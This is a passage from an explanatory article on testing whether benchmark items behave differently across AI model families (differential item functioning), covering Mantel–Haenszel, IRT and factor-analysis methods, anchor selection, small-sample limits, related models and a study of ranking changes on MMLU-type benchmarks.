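
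For the item in the table, β₂ is about −0.87 and β₃ is almost zero, which agrees with the Mantel–Haenszel result. For the second item, β₃ is about 0.77 logits per band, or 2.1 times its standard error, so this test detects the DIF that the pooled odds ratio missed.

In a tutorial also titled *Differential Item Functioning*, Derek Briggs and Claude Code applied both methods to a 31-question mathematics test taken by 755 female and 745 male students. On question 20, 28% of male students answered correctly, compared with 16% of female students, and the gap remained after matching on total score. The group term had a p-value of about 0.00002, while the interaction between group and score had a p-value of 0.96. The question was therefore harder for female students by a similar number of logits at every score.

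### The IRT likelihood-ratio test

The likelihood-ratio test replaces the total score with an ability that the IRT model estimates together with the item parameters. In the two-parameter version, the analyst fits two models. The first gives the studied item the same difficulty and discrimination in both families, and the second estimates them separately for each family. Both models keep the anchor items' parameters equal across families but allow the families to differ in the average and spread of their abilities.

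The second fit always matches the data at least as well, because it has two extra parameters. The test statistic measures the improvement:

G² = 2 × (log-likelihood of the second fit − log-likelihood of the first).

If the item has no DIF and the sample is large, G² exceeds 5.99 in only 5% of cases. If the log-likelihood rises from −2,410 to −2,406, for example, G² is 8 (p ≈ 0.018), and the analyst concludes that at least one of the item's parameters differs between the families. The analyst then frees the difficulty and the discrimination one at a time to find out which parameters differ.

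Lord's (1980) simpler alternative divides the difference between an item's estimated difficulties in the two families by the standard error of that difference. Halpin (2022), in *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling*, shows that if the analyst sets average ability to zero separately in each family, any real difference in ability shifts all the difficulties in one family relative to the other. The test then wrongly flags this shift as DIF, so the analyst has to link the two scales first.

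Another approach fits one IRT model to all groups together and compares the prediction errors, or residuals, by group. If a group does better on an item than its estimated ability predicts, the item may favor that group. Epoch AI made an informal comparison of this kind for a whole coding benchmark and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted. Residual-based tests also check whether such differences are statistically significant. However, they start from a fit that treats every item as invariant, so widespread DIF can distort the predictions.

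### Levels of invariance in factor analysis

Factor analysis uses a different vocabulary for the same problem. Cole and Lacey, in *Algorithms for Measurement Invariance Testing* (2023), explain that researchers who use factor analysis usually speak of measurement invariance, while those who use IRT speak of DIF. With one ability, the basic formula for a model's score on an item is

score = ν + λη + error.

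Here η is ability, the intercept ν is the expected score when ability is zero, and the loading λ is the increase in the expected score for each unit of ability. This form suits continuous results such as benchmark percentages. For items scored as success or failure, a nonlinear version has the log odds of success on the left side of the equation. The loading then corresponds to discrimination, and the intercept depends on difficulty.

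An analyst fits the formula to several families at once and adds restrictions in stages, checking after each stage whether the fit gets significantly worse.

| Level | What must be equal across families | What an evaluator can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The number of abilities and which items measure each | Whether the test has the same structure in each family |
| Metric | The same, plus the loadings | Gains in ability, and how ability relates to other variables |
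| Scalar | The same, plus the intercepts | Levels of ability |

Suppose a benchmark's expected score is 30 + 10η in family A and 22 + 10η in family B, where η is ability. The loadings are equal, so one unit of ability adds ten points in both families, and an evaluator can compare how much each developer's models improved between releases. The intercepts differ, so the scores themselves are not comparable across families. A model with η = 1 has an expected score of 40 in family A and 32 in family B. An evaluator who used family A's formula for both would underestimate the family B model's ability by 0.8 units.

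If the formula for family B were 22 + 6η, metric invariance would fail as well. A one-unit gain in ability would add only six points in family B, which the evaluator would read as a gain of 0.6 units.

CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind compares levels of ability, so it needs scalar invariance. A claim that two developers are improving at the same rate needs only metric invariance. A single item has non-uniform DIF if its loadings differ between model families, and uniform DIF if its loadings are equal but its intercepts differ.

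A test rarely has to meet a given level of invariance on every item. Under partial invariance, the analyst lets the parameters of a few items differ between families and uses the other items to keep the scale common. The analyst has to decide which parameters to hold equal, as when choosing anchor items.

### Matching depends on the items under test

Each of these methods needs DIF-free items for matching, but testing is meant to identify which items are DIF-free. Halpin (2022) traces the observation that this is circular to Angoff (1982).

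The error can be large. Suppose a test has 20 equally difficult items and ten of them are one logit harder for family B. A middling model from family B then has to be about half a logit more able than a model from family A to reach the same total score. After matching on total score, the ten sound items therefore look half a logit easier for family B, and the ten faulty ones look only half a logit harder. Half a logit is about 1.2 on the delta scale, so with enough data the analyst would rate all 20 items as having moderate differential item functioning and wrongly conclude that the ten sound items favor family B. Leaving the studied item out of the total score barely helps, because the other faulty items remain in it.

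**Purification** is the traditional remedy. The analyst tests every item, removes the flagged ones from the matching score and retests them all, either for two rounds or until the set of flagged items stops changing. Wallin and Huang's five-item example, in which the last two items are 0.6 and 0.8 logits easier for the second family, shows how this can work. Suppose the samples are so large that sampling error is negligible, and the analyst flags any item whose shift exceeds 0.43 logits, the ETS cut-off for moderate DIF.

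The average shift over the five items is 0.28 logits, so matching on all of them makes the first three look 0.28 logits harder for the second family and the last two look 0.32 and 0.52 logits easier. Only the fifth item is over the cut-off, so the analyst removes it. The average shift of the other four is 0.15 logits, which makes the fourth item look 0.45 logits easier. That is now over the cut-off, so the analyst removes the fourth item too. The three remaining items are the sound ones, and matching on them in a third round gives the correct shifts for all five.

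Now suppose that only the first two items are sound and that each of the other three is 0.8 logits easier for the second family. The average shift is 0.48 logits, so the two sound items look 0.48 logits harder and the three faulty ones look only 0.32 logits easier. The analyst removes the sound items and matches on the faulty ones, and further rounds keep the same faulty anchors. Wallin and Huang warn that a stable set of anchors does not prove that the anchors are invariant.

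Purification can fail even when most items are free of DIF. According to Halpin, the two-stage procedure does not control false positives when a quarter or more of the items are biased in the same direction. Zwick found that purification improves detection when DIF mostly favours one group but can reduce it when DIF is balanced between groups. Balanced shifts largely cancel in the total score, so removing items can make the matching worse. Zwick still recommends purification when nothing is known about the likely pattern of DIF.

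**Penalised estimation** finds the anchors and the DIF in one fit. The analyst gives every item its own shift δ between the families and minimises

−log-likelihood + λ Σ|δⱼ|.

Here λ is a number the analyst sets, not a factor loading. The fit keeps a non-zero shift only if it improves the match with the data enough to outweigh the penalty. The other shifts become exactly zero, and their items serve as anchors. A larger λ leaves fewer items with DIF.

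When several explanations fit the responses equally well, this method chooses the one with the smallest total shift. In the original five-item example, the true shifts total 1.4 logits. The rival explanation, which treats the fifth item as free of DIF, requires shifts totalling 2.6 logits, so the method correctly rejects it. Under the Rasch model, this rule amounts to treating the median shift as zero. It works if most items are free of DIF, or if about as many items favour one family as the other. If three of the five items are 0.8 logits easier for the second family, the method chooses the false explanation, which requires a total shift of only 1.6 logits, compared with 2.4 for the true one.

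Lyu, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Detecting Differential Item Functioning across Multiple Groups Using Group Pairwise Penalty*, give a case that is harder to judge because two explanations fit the responses equally well. Group A may have lower average ability, with 40% of the items favouring it, or the two groups may have equal average ability, with the other 60% of the items favouring group B. A penalised fit will give the first explanation because it involves fewer items with DIF, which is reasonable only if the analyst already believes that DIF is uncommon.

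The penalty also pulls large shifts toward zero, so it underestimates them. Lyu and colleagues limit this by capping the penalty, so that a shift above a threshold receives the same penalty as one at the threshold. Halpin is less enthusiastic about penalties in general. In Halpin's simulations, penalized methods performed much like the traditional ones.

**Robust scaling**, Halpin's alternative, treats items with DIF as outliers. Each item gives an estimate of the gap in ability between two families. If no item had DIF, these estimates would differ only by sampling error. In the five-item example, suppose the second family is truly one logit more able. The first three items then give a gap of 1.0, the fourth 1.6 and the fifth 1.8. Their plain average is 1.28.

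The robust method starts from a provisional gap, such as the median, and weights each item by its distance from that gap. An item at the provisional gap has full weight, and one halfway to a cut-off has a weight of 0.56. An item beyond the cut-off has no weight and counts as having DIF. The cut-off depends on the item's standard error and the false-positive rate the analyst wants, usually 5%. With standard errors of 0.25, the cut-off is 0.49 logits, so the fourth and fifth items drop out. The analyst recalculates the gap from the weighted items and repeats the process until the gap settles, here at 1.0.

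Halpin (2024), in *Differential test functioning via robust scaling*, proves that with enough test-takers the estimate approaches the most common value among the items. This is the true gap whenever fewer than half of the items have DIF. If every item with DIF has a different shift, two items without DIF are enough. For example, with shifts of 0, 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2, the most common value is zero, whereas a penalised fit would take the median, 0.5, as zero. The guarantee requires standard errors much smaller than the differences between the shifts.

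Robust scaling requires faulty items to have different shifts. This condition may often fail for model families, as it might for ExploitBench's V8 tasks. If the faulty tasks share a shift, it could become the most common value, and robust scaling would then treat the sound tasks as outliers.

Halpin's 2024 paper also proposes subtracting the robust gap from the plain average and testing whether the difference is zero. In the example, the difference is 0.28 logits, or about 49 points on CAISI's scale. An evaluator who mainly wants to compare two developers can use this test to see whether DIF changes the result, without judging each item separately. A difference of zero may mean that no items have DIF or that the items' shifts cancel out.

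Some methods replace the assumption that most items are free of DIF with a different one. Bayesian approximate invariance lets every item differ a little between groups and assumes that the differences are small and centred on zero. This may be more realistic for model families, whose training differs in many ways, but a disadvantage that affects every item in the same direction would still look like lower ability. Alignment, developed mainly for comparing many groups, chooses the common scale that makes the pattern of differences as simple as possible.

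When analysts choose anchors from the same responses they later use to test items, an ordinary confidence interval leaves out the uncertainty about whether the anchors were the right choice, because it treats them as known in advance. Wallin and Huang note that refitting the model without the penalty reduces the bias in the estimates but does not correct the intervals. They recommend repeating the analysis with several plausible anchor sets and checking which conclusions still hold.

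### More than two families

Five families form ten pairs to compare, and the eleven families in *CurveShift* form 55. The likelihood-ratio test can instead compare all the families at once. For five families, the fit with separate parameters has eight more parameters than the restricted fit, because it adds a difficulty and a discrimination for each family except the reference. A significant result indicates that the item behaves differently between at least two families, and follow-up comparisons are used to identify which ones.

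Most penalised methods compare every family with one reference family. Researchers often choose the largest group, which in *CurveShift* would be OpenAI with 18 models. The method would then not directly penalise differences between, for example, Anthropic's and DeepSeek's models. Lyu and colleagues give an example with four groups whose estimated difficulties on an item are 0, −0.1, 0.1 and 0. No group differs from the first by more than 0.1, but the second and third differ by 0.2. The result can also depend on which group is the reference.

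One solution is to penalise differences in the item's difficulty between all pairs of groups. In the example, the total penalised difference rises from 0.2 to 0.6, so the method is more likely to set all four difficulties equal and use the item as an anchor. Small groups also benefit because their estimates draw on data from larger groups that behave similarly.

Moderated nonlinear factor analysis can handle models that belong to one family by developer and another by base model, because it lets an item's parameters depend on several recorded traits at once, including continuous ones such as release date. It can also estimate any effect that a combination of developer and base model has beyond their separate effects. The analyst has to specify these terms in advance. Rasch trees instead search the recorded traits for the splits that produce the largest differences in item parameters, so the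 significance test has to account for the search.

### Many tests, and small differences

Testing each item at the 5% level would produce, on average, about two false positives among 40 items and 14 among 285, even if no item had DIF. Comparing all ten pairs of five families on 40 items takes 400 tests, of which about 20 would be significant by chance. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study from the testing organisation ACT, concludes that when only about 5% of items are flagged, a sizeable share may be false positives. A stricter threshold would remove some of them but would also miss more real DIF. The actual error rate may also differ from 5%, because it can vary with test length and sample size, as Kim notes in *Controlling Type I Error Rate in Evaluating Differential Item Functioning*.

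The Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. For 40 items, the p-value must be below 0.00125, so the Mantel–Haenszel example, at about 0.005, would no longer be significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the expected share of false positives among the flagged items. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.00125, the second with 0.0025, the third with 0.00375 and so on. The analyst then finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, and flags that item and every item with a smaller p-value. The example item would be flagged if at least three other items had smaller p-values.

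A difference can be real but too small to matter. In Briggs and Claude Code's mathematics test, eight of the 31 questions showed significant DIF at the 5% level, more than the one or two expected by chance. Only three had an absolute delta above 1, and none reached 1.5. The other five were negligible by the ETS cut-offs.

Cichrová and colleagues translate those cut-offs into chances of success. If models from the reference family solve an item half the time, equally able models from the focal family solve it just under 40% of the time at a delta of −1, about 35% at −1.5, and 30% at about −2.0, the value in the worked example.

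The label can also depend on the measure. Cichrová and colleagues ran simulations with 1,008 combinations of sample size, test length and other features. For a uniform shift of 0.6 units in difficulty and samples of at least 500, most methods classified the DIF as moderate or large, but one common measure, the improvement in the regression's R² when the analyst adds the family term, classified it as negligible. Some measures based on differences in success rates erred in the other direction, often classifying a shift of only 0.2 units as moderate in large samples.

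*The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026) compares 4,750 American and 1,016 South African students on a 30-question physics test. It uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to account for testing many questions at once, and sorts the questions by effect size using Cohen's h, a measure of the distance between two success rates, with cut-offs at 0.2 and 0.5. An evaluator could do the same for model families, but would need to match the models on ability first, because a difference in raw success rates includes impact as well as DIF. The sample sizes would be harder to reproduce, since most families have far fewer models than even NCES's guideline of 700 students in the larger group and 300 in the smaller.

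## Can these tests be trusted when there are few models and many are related?

Psychometricians developed DIF tests for exams with many test-takers and few questions, but AI evaluations usually have few models and many questions. *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model* (2026), a study of methods for human tests, simulates 500 or 1,000 people answering 20 or 30 items. The CyBench matrix has only 8 models for its 40 items, and CAISI's scale is based on 35 models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* covers 192 models, a large number for this field, but it uses more than 5,000 questions, so questions outnumber models by about 26 to 1.

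Adding items does not make up for having few models. In simulations, Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, varied the number of items and the number of models between 25 and 1,000. The error in a model's estimated ability shrank with the square root of the number of items, while the error in an item's difficulty and discrimination shrank with the square root of the number of models. An evaluator who adds 1,000 hacking tasks will therefore learn more about each model's ability, but very little about whether a given task is harder for one family.

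### What estimation software can recover

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested whether the usual software copes with data of this shape. They took realistic item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks and simulated response matrices under three common IRT models. Because they had set the true values themselves, they could check the estimates against them. They did this in 18,000 simulated conditions with four estimation tools:

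- Marginal maximum likelihood, the classical method, averages over an assumed distribution of abilities, usually a bell curve.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws thousands of plausible sets of parameters, which is slow but shows how uncertain they are.
- Variational inference saves time by fitting a simpler distribution that approximates the full answer.
- The neural pseudo-Siamese estimator trains a pair of neural networks, one for models and one for items. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, introduced it and applied it to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks.

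Classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. Scalable estimators could handle the size but could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve. Both conditions are common in AI evaluation. For example, a matrix that combines small open models with frontier models may have two clusters of ability and few models in between.

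The classical method can fail even with thousands of models. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, used 2,211 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. The standard R package for IRT, mirt, converged on benchmarks of 541 and 756 items but failed on all four larger ones, which had 1,192 to 12,032 items. Qu and colleagues attribute such failures to awkward data, such as items that nearly all models solve or nearly all fail. They left the variational package py-irt out of the comparison on real benchmarks because it was much less accurate in their simulations. Their own algorithm was at least 41 times faster than the fastest alternative on these six benchmarks, and about as accurate or better in simulations. That speed makes large matrices manageable, but it cannot add information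 about a family with only six members.

A DIF test also needs standard errors, which some tools do not supply. Without them, an analyst cannot tell whether a one-logit gap between two families is larger than chance would produce. The pseudo-Siamese estimator gives only a single best value for each parameter, and *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) adds an approximate measure of uncertainty after training.

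The Mantel–Haenszel test avoids most of these computing problems because it only counts successes within score bands. It still needs enough models to count.

### How large a difference a small family can reveal

In the worked example of the Mantel–Haenszel test, 120 models from each family gave a standard error of 0.29 logits. With the same success rates but only six models per family, the standard error would be

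0.29 × √(120 / 6) ≈ 1.3 logits.

An estimate has to be about two standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, so only estimated differences of roughly 2.6 logits or more would be significant. A shift of 2.6 logits would lower a model's chance of success from 50% to 7%. The item in the example was 0.87 logits harder for family B, and a test with six models per family would detect that difference only about one time in ten. When it did, the estimate would be at least about three times the true value, because smaller estimates would not be significant.

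The table applies the same scaling to other family sizes. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, although their items had different success rates from those assumed here.

| Models in family A | Models in family B | Standard error, in logits | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 120 | 0.29 | 0.6 |
| 21 | 11 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | 6 | 0.93 | 1.8 |
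| 6 | 6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

The number of models in the smaller family limits how small a difference the test can detect. If DeepSeek has six models in the matrix, the test will usually miss differences below 1.8 logits, even with hundreds of Llama models added. An evaluator would need about 200 models in each family for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.64 logits, the ETS cut-off for strong DIF.

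The square-root rule is probably optimistic for very small families. Takayama and Shimizu fitted their curve only to simulations with at least 100 models. If two families each have six models, with two in each of three score bands, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways to assign the family labels within the bands. Even if every family A model solved an item and every family B model failed it, the exact two-sided p-value would be 2/216, or about 0.009. The Bonferroni limit for 40 items is 0.00125, so no item could have a p-value low enough to meet it. The Benjamini–Hochberg method would flag such an item only if at least eight of the 40 items separated the families just as perfectly.

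An evaluator who tests two families of six models each on 40 hacking tasks and finds no significant DIF has learned almost nothing about invariance, because even a DIF estimate of exactly zero would have a 95% interval from about −2.6 to 2.6 logits.

### Related models are not independent test-takers

Researchers can enlarge a model family by including models that other people have built from the same base. A fine-tune starts from an existing model's weights and trains them further. A merge combines the weights of several models, and a distilled model learns from another model's answers. All three can inherit knowledge and gaps from their source. If a base model memorised the solution to a hacking task, thirty fine-tunes may all solve that task for the same reason. A standard test would count these as thirty independent successes, although they amount to little more than one piece of evidence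 about the family.

Public leaderboards contain many duplicate and related models. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analysed 1,000 open-weight models on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Removing duplicates left 869 distinct models, which came from only 50 combinations of base family and size.

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. If models come in groups of m relatives, and the results of two relatives on an item have a correlation of ρ after matching on ability, then

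effective number of models = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If 1,000 models fall into 50 equal groups, each group has 20 models (m = 20). A correlation of 0.3 within groups would reduce the effective number of models to about 150, and the true standard error would be 2.6 times the reported one. A test that should flag 5% of sound items would flag about 45%. Even a correlation of 0.05 would raise the false-positive rate to about 16%. These correlations are hypothetical, and the real values probably differ between items, since related models are most alike on items that depend on something they all inherited.

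Duplicate models mostly affect how certain an estimate appears, and need not change the estimate. When Paquin and Jain removed duplicates from an analysis of how reasoning depth affects models of different ability, the correlations changed by no more than 0.002. They conclude that the duplicates had inflated the statistical significance of the effect but not its size. They also estimated item difficulties separately on two random sets of 500 models, and the estimates correlated at 0.99. But random halves of a leaderboard contain relatives of the same base models, so this agreement does not show that a new set of base models would give the same difficulties.

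Dependence between models does no harm if the conclusion is only about the models tested. If thirty fine-tunes inherited a leaked solution, the task is easier for those thirty. But it would be a mistake to conclude with high confidence that the task is also easier for the developer's other models.

Model names do not always show which models are related. *Spanner* (2026) measures relatedness from the models' weights, even across different architectures and tokenizers. Its test set contains 117 models from 34 lineages, but 87 of them are Qwen models, including 33 third-party fine-tunes. This method could help an evaluator group open-weight models before a DIF analysis, but outsiders cannot use it on closed models because they do not have the weights.

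Distillation can also make it unclear which family a model belongs to. If a developer trains a Llama model on a Qwen model's answers, the result may have Llama's tokenizer and some of Qwen's knowledge. Counting it as a Llama model could hide a real difference between the two families.

### When one family is stronger throughout

Matching works only where both families have models of similar ability. In the Mantel–Haenszel test, a score band with only one family in it contributes nothing, and a lopsided band contributes little. If success rates are similar across bands, each band's weight is roughly

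(models from A × models from B) / all models in the band.

Suppose each family has 42 models. If both families have 14 models in each of three bands, the weights add up to 21. If family A has 32 models in the low band, 8 in the middle and 2 in the high band, and family B has the reverse, the weights add up to 7.8. The standard error rises by about 64%, and the 84 models provide roughly as much information as two evenly spread families of 16 models each. If all of family A's models were in the low band and all of family B's in the high band, the test could not be run.

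This problem is likely in comparisons at the frontier. DeepSeek V4 Pro is far below GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale. Until DeepSeek has a model near GPT-5.5's level, nobody can test whether the hardest hacking tasks are harder for its models than for equally able OpenAI models. V4 Pro can be matched only with older or smaller OpenAI models, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 mini, so a difference between matched models could come from their age or size instead of their developer.

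An IRT model or a logistic regression will still produce an estimate, because it assumes a shape for the item's curve and extends it to abilities that one family lacks. The answer then depends on that shape. Consider a four-option question on which a model that does not know the answer guesses correctly a quarter of the time:

P = 0.25 + 0.75 × σ(θ − b).

Suppose b is 0 for everyone, so the question has no DIF, and the analyst knows the models' abilities from tasks without answer options. Family A's models are all at θ = −2 and answer the question correctly 34% of the time. Family B's are all at θ = 2 and answer it correctly 91% of the time. If the analyst fits the Rasch formula, which has no guessing term, they would calculate a difficulty of −1.3 for family A and −0.3 for family B. The question would appear one logit harder for family B solely because the analyst used the wrong curve. If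 the families overlapped in ability, the analyst could compare models at the same ability and would find no difference.

To fix this, the evaluator needs weaker models from the stronger family or stronger models from the weaker one. Adding more models of the same kind would not help. Older releases and smaller versions can serve as the weaker models, but using them mixes differences in age and size with differences between developers.

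### What repeated attempts can repair

Running each model several times on the same task is easier than finding new models, and it averages out chance successes and failures. Differences between models of the same family remain, because a task may be harder for one model than for another even when their overall ability is equal.

Let τ be the standard deviation of those differences in logits, n the number of independent models per family and R the number of attempts per model. For a task that models solve about half the time, the standard error of the gap between two families is roughly

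√(2 × (τ² + 4/R) / n).

The 4 is the approximate variance, in squared logits, from a single attempt. Making more attempts reduces only that term, whereas adding models reduces every term. The table assumes τ = 1.

| Models per family | Attempts per model | Runs per family | Standard error, in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 1.29 |
| 6 | 5 | 30 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 100 | 600 | 0.59 |
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 0.41 |

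Five attempts, the number UK AISI used on its short hacking tasks, would remove much of the error. The benefit of further attempts would shrink quickly. Even unlimited attempts would leave a standard error of 0.58 logits, so differences below about 1.1 logits would usually go undetected. Testing sixty models with one attempt each would be more precise than testing six models with a hundred attempts each, while using a tenth of the runs.

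Treating the attempts as separate models would hide this limit. An analyst who entered 600 attempts by six models as 600 test-takers would report a standard error of about 0.13 instead of 0.59. Takayama and Shimizu also point out that repeated queries can reduce noise but do not create independent respondents.

*Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) used 20 stored responses from each Qwen3 model to each item in six benchmarks, and repeated its analysis with random subsets of 5, 10 and 15. Larger subsets agreed better with the full set on which items needed review. The extra responses made the estimates steadier for those Qwen3 models but could not show how other models would behave.

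For multiple-choice questions, the probability a model assigns to the correct option can reduce noise in a similar way. Takayama and Shimizu started with 100 simulated models scored right or wrong and found that adding 50 with these probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 scored right or wrong. They assumed the probabilities were less noisy than single answers and had the same average. Some developers do not release these probabilities, and the method does not work directly for models that reason before answering or for tasks such as hacking challenges.

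### Designs that help

An evaluator with many open-weight models can split them by uploader, the person or organisation that published each one. Zheng and Yang kept at most five models per uploader in each family, divided the models into two halves, and put all of an uploader's models in the same half. They estimated DIF separately in each half and checked whether the same items stood out. To measure how much agreement chance would produce, they shuffled one half's results 500 times among items of similar content and difficulty. On all five benchmarks, the real agreement was higher than in any of the shuffles.

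This design prevents one prolific uploader's models from both creating a pattern and confirming it. Different uploaders may still have fine-tuned the same base model, so the two halves are not fully independent. Zheng and Yang also repeated their analysis without models whose names indicated merging, distillation or similar changes, but ordinary fine-tunes remained. Splitting by base model would be a stricter test. Neither split helps much when a developer has only six closed models that it trained itself.

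**Permutation tests** replace the usual formulas for significance. The analyst shuffles the family labels many times, recalculates the DIF each time and counts how often the shuffled result is at least as large as the real one. The analyst has to shuffle labels only among models of similar ability, or impact could look like DIF, and has to move related models together.

Paquin and Jain show how much that last rule can matter, in an analysis where the related units were questions from the same subject. They asked whether features of a question's text predicted difficulty better in science and mathematics than in other subjects. The difference had a p-value below 0.0001 when they shuffled questions individually, but 0.08 when they shuffled whole subjects.

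Keeping relatives together also shows how little evidence there may be. With three unrelated lineages in each family, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10. With four in each, it is 0.03. Resampling whole lineages, as *Spanner* does with its 34, gives confidence intervals instead, but this also becomes unreliable when there are only a few lineages.

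**Screening the response matrix** can catch some problems before fitting. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) counts how often a weaker model beats a stronger one on an item, and how often a model solves a harder item but fails an easier one. It accepts a matrix only if neither happens in more than 30% of comparisons, and if models and items both differ enough to be informative. After fitting, it checks whether separate estimation runs reached the same answer. These checks can reveal a matrix too noisy for IRT, but a matrix that passes them all can still contain items with large DIF.

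**Simulation from the fitted model** shows what a test can detect in a particular matrix. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) describes the basic steps. The analyst uses the estimated abilities and difficulties to calculate every AI model's chance of success on every item, simulates new successes and failures from those chances, and refits the statistical model to the simulated data. If the new estimates are far from the values that generated the data, the original estimates are not trustworthy.

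The same procedure can expose a false pattern. Paquin and Jain found that more capable models seemed to lose more accuracy as questions required longer reasoning, with a correlation of −0.77 between ability and sensitivity to reasoning depth. They then simulated responses from a fitted model that included guessing but no such effect, and the correlation was −0.90. Guessing alone could therefore have produced the pattern. When they estimated the effect and guessing together, only a small effect remained.

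For DIF, an evaluator can simulate the matrix twice, keeping the real number of models in each family and their real spread of ability. The first simulation has no DIF and shows how many items the test flags by mistake. In the second, the evaluator makes a few items one or two logits harder for one family and counts how often the test finds them. Related models need shared deviations in both simulations, because simulating them as independent would make the test look more reliable than it is.

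## Do item difficulties shift between model families?

Some item difficulties do shift between model families on general benchmarks. The most thorough evidence comes from Zheng and Yang (September 2026), who found questions that were easier for one family of open-weight models than for similarly able models from another. Many of the same differences appeared in a separate set of models. Scoring models only on the questions that behave most alike across families hardly changed the overall rankings, but it often changed which of two nearly tied models ranked higher.

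### Adjusting for several abilities

Zheng and Yang used response matrices for five benchmarks. MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro contain exam questions from many subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) contains reasoning puzzles. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, and in WinoGrande it works out which of two things a sentence refers to. Each matrix covered 1,267 to 14,042 items and 1,823 to 5,000 models.

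With a single ability θ, many of these items would show DIF for an uninteresting reason. If Qwen models were better at mathematics than Llama models with the same total score, every mathematics question would seem to favour Qwen. Zheng and Yang therefore used multidimensional IRT, which gives each AI model several abilities and each item a separate weight for each ability:

log odds of success = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + aₖθₖ + b + δ.

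Here b is the item's easiness, so a higher value means an easier item, and δ is the extra advantage the model's family has on that item.

They first estimated the ability terms, without using the family labels, by singular value decomposition, which finds the patterns of success and failure that best summarise the matrix. To choose the number of patterns, or abilities, they tested how well they could predict the answers of models from uploaders left out of the fit using different numbers of them. They selected 8 for WinoGrande and 128 for MMLU. They then held the ability terms fixed and estimated b for each item and δ for each combination of item and family. An item's δ values sum to zero across the five families, and its DIF is the difference between the highest and the lowest. If the values are 0.5, 0.2, 0, −0.3 and −0.4, the DIF is 0.9 logits.

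With this many abilities in the adjustment, δ may understate the difference between families. If all Llama models share a habit, one of the 128 abilities may capture it, even though the fit had no family labels. δ may also overstate the difference, because some real differences in ability may remain in it. In five of the ten fits, predictions were best at the largest number of abilities that Zheng and Yang tried, so a larger number might have explained more.

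### Rankings on the items with the least DIF

To see whether DIF affects model comparisons, Zheng and Yang built a shorter version of each benchmark. They grouped the items by subject or task and by easiness, kept the half of each group with the least DIF, and weighted the groups so that each counted as much as in the full benchmark. They repeated the estimation and selection three times, as in purification. They chose the items using models from one half of the uploaders and ranked models from the other half, then swapped the halves, so that no uploader's models could influence the choice of items used to rank them.

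Any shorter test changes some rankings by chance. For comparison, Zheng and Yang drew 1,000 random subsets of each benchmark that matched the shortened test in length and in its mix of subjects and easiness.

The Kendall correlation measures how often two rankings put pairs of models in the same order, and equals 1 if they agree on every pair. Between the full and low-DIF rankings, it ranged from .900 to .948 across benchmarks. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families changed order. The table covers the pairs whose full scores were within one percentage point of each other. Its last column uses a second method of estimating the abilities.

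| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on low-DIF items | Reversed on random items | Difference, in points | Difference with second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 | 23.1 |
| BBH | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 | 7.5 |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 | 9.2 |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 | 12.0 |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 | 2.7 |

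On the first four benchmarks, none of the 1,000 random subsets reversed as many near ties as the low-DIF items did. The reversal rate on MMLU-Pro was close to 50%, the level at which the full score would not help predict which of two near-tied models would lead on the low-DIF items.

We can roughly estimate the size of the shifts in percentage points by assuming that the gaps between near-tied models are spread evenly from zero to one point, and that changing the items adds a normally distributed amount to each gap. A typical shift of 0.4 points would then produce the 16% reversal rate seen with random halves of MMLU, while the 41% rate on low-DIF items would require a shift of about two points. A two-point shift would also reverse about 17% of pairs within five points of each other, close to the 15% that actually reversed.

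Two-point shifts matter on leaderboards where models are tenths of a point apart. On CAISI's hacking challenges, shifts of that size could not reverse the 39-point gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but they could affect whether DeepSeek V4 Pro or GPT-5.4 mini ranks higher, since both score 32%. This assumes that hacking challenges shift between families about as much as MMLU questions do, which the benchmarks here are not enough to establish.

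WinoGrande is the exception, and its small size only partly explains the null result. Scoring two models on a random half of its 1,267 items typically moves the gap between them by about 1.2 points, which is enough to reverse a third of near ties. By the same rough calculation, adding a two-point shift like MMLU's would have raised the reversal rate from 35% to about 42%, and a one-point shift would have raised it to about 38%. The null result is therefore good evidence against a large effect on WinoGrande but weaker evidence against a small one.

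### How much of the effect belongs to families

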